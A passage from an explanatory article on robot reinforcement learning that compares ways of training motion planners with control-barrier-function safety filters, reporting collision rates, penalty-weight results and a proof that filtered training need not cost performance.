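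With distillation, executed actions and local sensing, the planners had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes across six settings. By the rule of three, the overall collision rate in these scenes is probably below about 1 in 600. The table suggests that distillation was the main reason, since it eliminated collisions in the three-robot test whatever it was combined with, even SAC. However, a planner trained by distillation alone can only imitate the simple controller and the filter. Adding rewards brought more robots to their goals in the 16-robot test but also led to more collisions.

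Seeing more of the scene didn't make the planner safer. When each robot received the position of everything in the arena, 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles had a collision. Those planners sent robots through narrow gaps. Planners with local sensing had their robots wait instead, and some of those robots never reached their goals.

### How far the result extends

The study also has a mathematical guarantee, for robots that can change speed instantly. Its filter used α = 3 and a margin of 7.5 centimetres around obstacles. If the planner never approaches an obstacle more than

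3 × 0.075 = 0.225 metres per second

faster than the filter would have allowed, the robot cannot hit it, however long it runs. Small errors don't add up, because the permitted speed falls as the robot moves into the margin and eventually becomes a required retreat. A planner that is consistently 0.15 metres per second too fast goes at most 5 centimetres into the margin.

The researchers link this excess speed to how closely the planner copies the filter, which they can measure during training. To get a collision probability from that, they must assume that the invented situations cover the ones the robots actually reach. For robots with momentum, the delay between commands can use up most of the margin, so the researchers rely on tests instead.

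Larger teams eventually reach situations that training didn't cover. Planners trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With random starting points and goals, collisions occurred in less than 1% of episodes with up to 16 robots and in 3.3% with 20. When all the robots crossed in the middle, collisions began in teams of more than 12.

Testing a planner only in its training scenes can favor a version that collides more often in crowds. Gadipudi and colleagues varied how much weight the training gave to copying the filter. With three robots, no version collided. With 16 robots, the version with the most weight on copying collided in 1.3% of episodes and the version with the least collided in 36%. The version with the least weight had also brought more robots to their goals in the three-robot test, 97.9% compared with 93.3%, so a developer relying on that test would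 probably have chosen it.

They also flew small quadrotors without a filter, three or five at a time. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything, although three of those flights had only virtual obstacles. In the remaining flight, two drones met in a central gap and the planner steered them into each other. With one failure in 18 flights, the true failure rate for flights like these could be as high as about 27%. Cameras around the room supplied the drones' positions, so the flights don't test how the planner would handle errors in onboard sensing.

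### Charging the planner for corrections

A simpler way to make a planner less dependent on its filter is to penalise the size of each correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried this on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a figure of eight. They made the permitted area 5% smaller than the figure, so the quadrotor would leave the area if it followed the path perfectly.

| Training | Score with the filter on | Score with the filter off |
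|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The planners with weights of 0.1 and 10 look almost equally good with the filter on, but the one with a weight of 0.1 can hardly fly the course without it. That weight penalizes bad commands so lightly that the planner could rely on the filter for much of the flying.

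The scores measure how closely the drone followed the path, not whether it was safe. Every planner in the study broke the limits when flying without the filter, though less often when trained with heavier penalties. Even the planner trained with a penalty weight of 10, which followed the path well without the filter, still broke them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on, and they designed the training with that in mind.

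Training behind the filter still had clear advantages. The unprotected planner broke the limits in 82.8% of its training steps, against about 0.2% for the filtered ones. On a real quadrotor with the filter on, the planners trained behind it scored between 305.5 and 316.1 out of 375. A planner trained with no filter or penalty scored 263.5, but one trained with only a penalty for breaking the limits scored 311.7. So a developer who can accept violations in simulation may get most of the filter's benefit from an ordinary penalty.

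### Rewarding safe commands

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) set out in *CBF-RL* to make the filter unnecessary after training. They kept a barrier-function filter on during training and added two penalties to the reward. The first penalizes the planner for the amount by which its command breaks the barrier condition. At the wall, that amount is 0.1 for a command of 0.5 and 4.6 for a command of 5. The second penalty is bounded and grows with the distance between the planner's command and the corrected one.

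The test used a simulated robot that had to cross a flat area with obstacles, in 1,000 random layouts. A planner trained behind the filter with the ordinary reward succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter on and 38.7% with it off. A planner trained with no protection succeeded in 51.4%, so in this test, training with the filter alone left the planner less able to avoid failure without it than unprotected training did. A planner trained with both the filter and the new reward succeeded in 99.0% of layouts with the filter on and 92.7% with it off.

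Most of that gain came from the reward. A planner trained with the new reward but no filter succeeded in 91.9% of layouts, too close to the 92.7% achieved with both to tell them apart. The filter prevented collisions during training and sped up learning. It may also have made the planner more robust. With random disturbances added to the robot's motion, the planner trained with both succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the reward alone.

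Yang and colleagues then used the same approach on a Unitree G1 humanoid, with no filter running on the real robot. The robot steered around obstacles even when an operator's command would have caused a collision, and it climbed 30-centimetre steps where a planner trained without the additions stumbled. These demonstrations give little evidence of how often the robot would fail. The reasons for omitting the filter are that noisy position estimates can make it err and that a humanoid has little computing time to spare. But the planner uses the same estimates, and without a filter nothing checks how it responds to them.

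Gadipudi and colleagues got much worse results when they applied this reward to teams. With one robot, collisions occurred in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots that had momentum, they occurred in 23% to 67%, and with four obstacles few robots reached their goals even when the filter was on. The reward penalizes a robot for approaching anything too fast, and in a crowded crossing every route approaches something. The comparison isn't entirely fair to CBF-RL, which its designers built for single robots and trained with a different learning method. Still, the results suggest that a reward that teaches one robot caution can keep robots in a group from reaching their goals.

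### A proof that filtering need not cost performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training behind a filter can still produce the best possible safe behaviour.

The proof requires a perfect filter, one that never lets the robot leave the largest possible safe set and never changes a command that would keep the robot inside it. Training must start from safe states, the rewards must be bounded, and the robot's dynamics, the reward and the filter must not change over time. The learning method must be one that would find the best solution to an ordinary problem of this kind. The same filter must stay on after training.

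Behind a perfect filter, the best score any planner can reach equals the best score a safe planner can reach without the filter. The best safe planner earns the same reward either way, because the filter leaves its actions unchanged. An unsafe planner can't score higher, because the filter turns its commands into behaviour that a safe planner could have produced.

Action aliasing doesn't affect this conclusion. If 0.4 metres per second is the best safe speed near the wall, a planner that commands 5 is slowed to 0.4 and still gets the full reward. Aliasing can make the best solution harder to find, as Markgraf and colleagues showed, but the proof assumes that the learning method finds it.

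Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square of walls. One filter simulated each command followed by a learned fallback, and let the command through only if the car could still come to a stop. It allowed no violations in any training run. Another relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than with no filter. The planners trained behind either filter finished with scores at least as high as those trained without one. Neither filter met the proof's definition of perfect, so the experiments suggest that a good approximation can be enough, at least on simple tasks.

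### Why both results can be true

The proof assumes that the filter stays on, while the Berkeley study tests planners after removing it. A planner that commands 5 metres per second near a wall can perform very well with the filter and crash without it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' planner with the lightest penalty is a real example.

A planner trained this way can also have a very high intervention rate while the robot behaves as well as possible. Without a penalty for overrides, training doesn't discourage those that don't reduce the planner's reward, so it may command 5 at every wall. The high rate would correctly indicate that the planner is unsafe without the safety layer, but not that the robot is doing its job badly.

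If the filter is going to stay on, there is good evidence for training the planner behind it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) extended the proof to games between two robots, provided both play safely, and tested the method on simulated four-legged robots racing for each other's end of a small field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The planner trained behind a filter won 76.5% of its games and avoided violations in 90.0%. A planner trained instead with a penalty for violations won 52.8% and avoided them in 75.9%. Adding the same filter to this planner after training raised its share of games without violations to 89.2%, but it won only 53.5%.

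In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter only after training cut one planner's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. That planner had trained in games that ended at each violation. Wu and colleagues explain that planners trained without a filter keep proposing unsafe commands, and the constant corrections interfere with their tactics. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the planner through the filter it will use, with no safety term in the task reward.

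These filters are learned approximations, and 10% of games still had a violation. Wu and colleagues say that guarantees for imperfect filters remain an open question. The planner might also learn bad habits from an imperfect filter. If the filter protects the gripper but not the forearm, and the quickest route brushes a glass with the forearm, reinforcement learning will favour that route unless the reward penalises breaking the glass.

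A planner that relies on the filter also relies on the filter's settings staying the same. Suppose a team changes α from 2 to 10 because the robot seems too slow. At 0.2 metres from the wall, the speed limit rises from 0.4 to 2 metres per second. A planner that has always commanded 5 metres per second there will now drive at 2, a speed it has never experienced so close to a wall, and its training hasn't taught it to command a lower speed.
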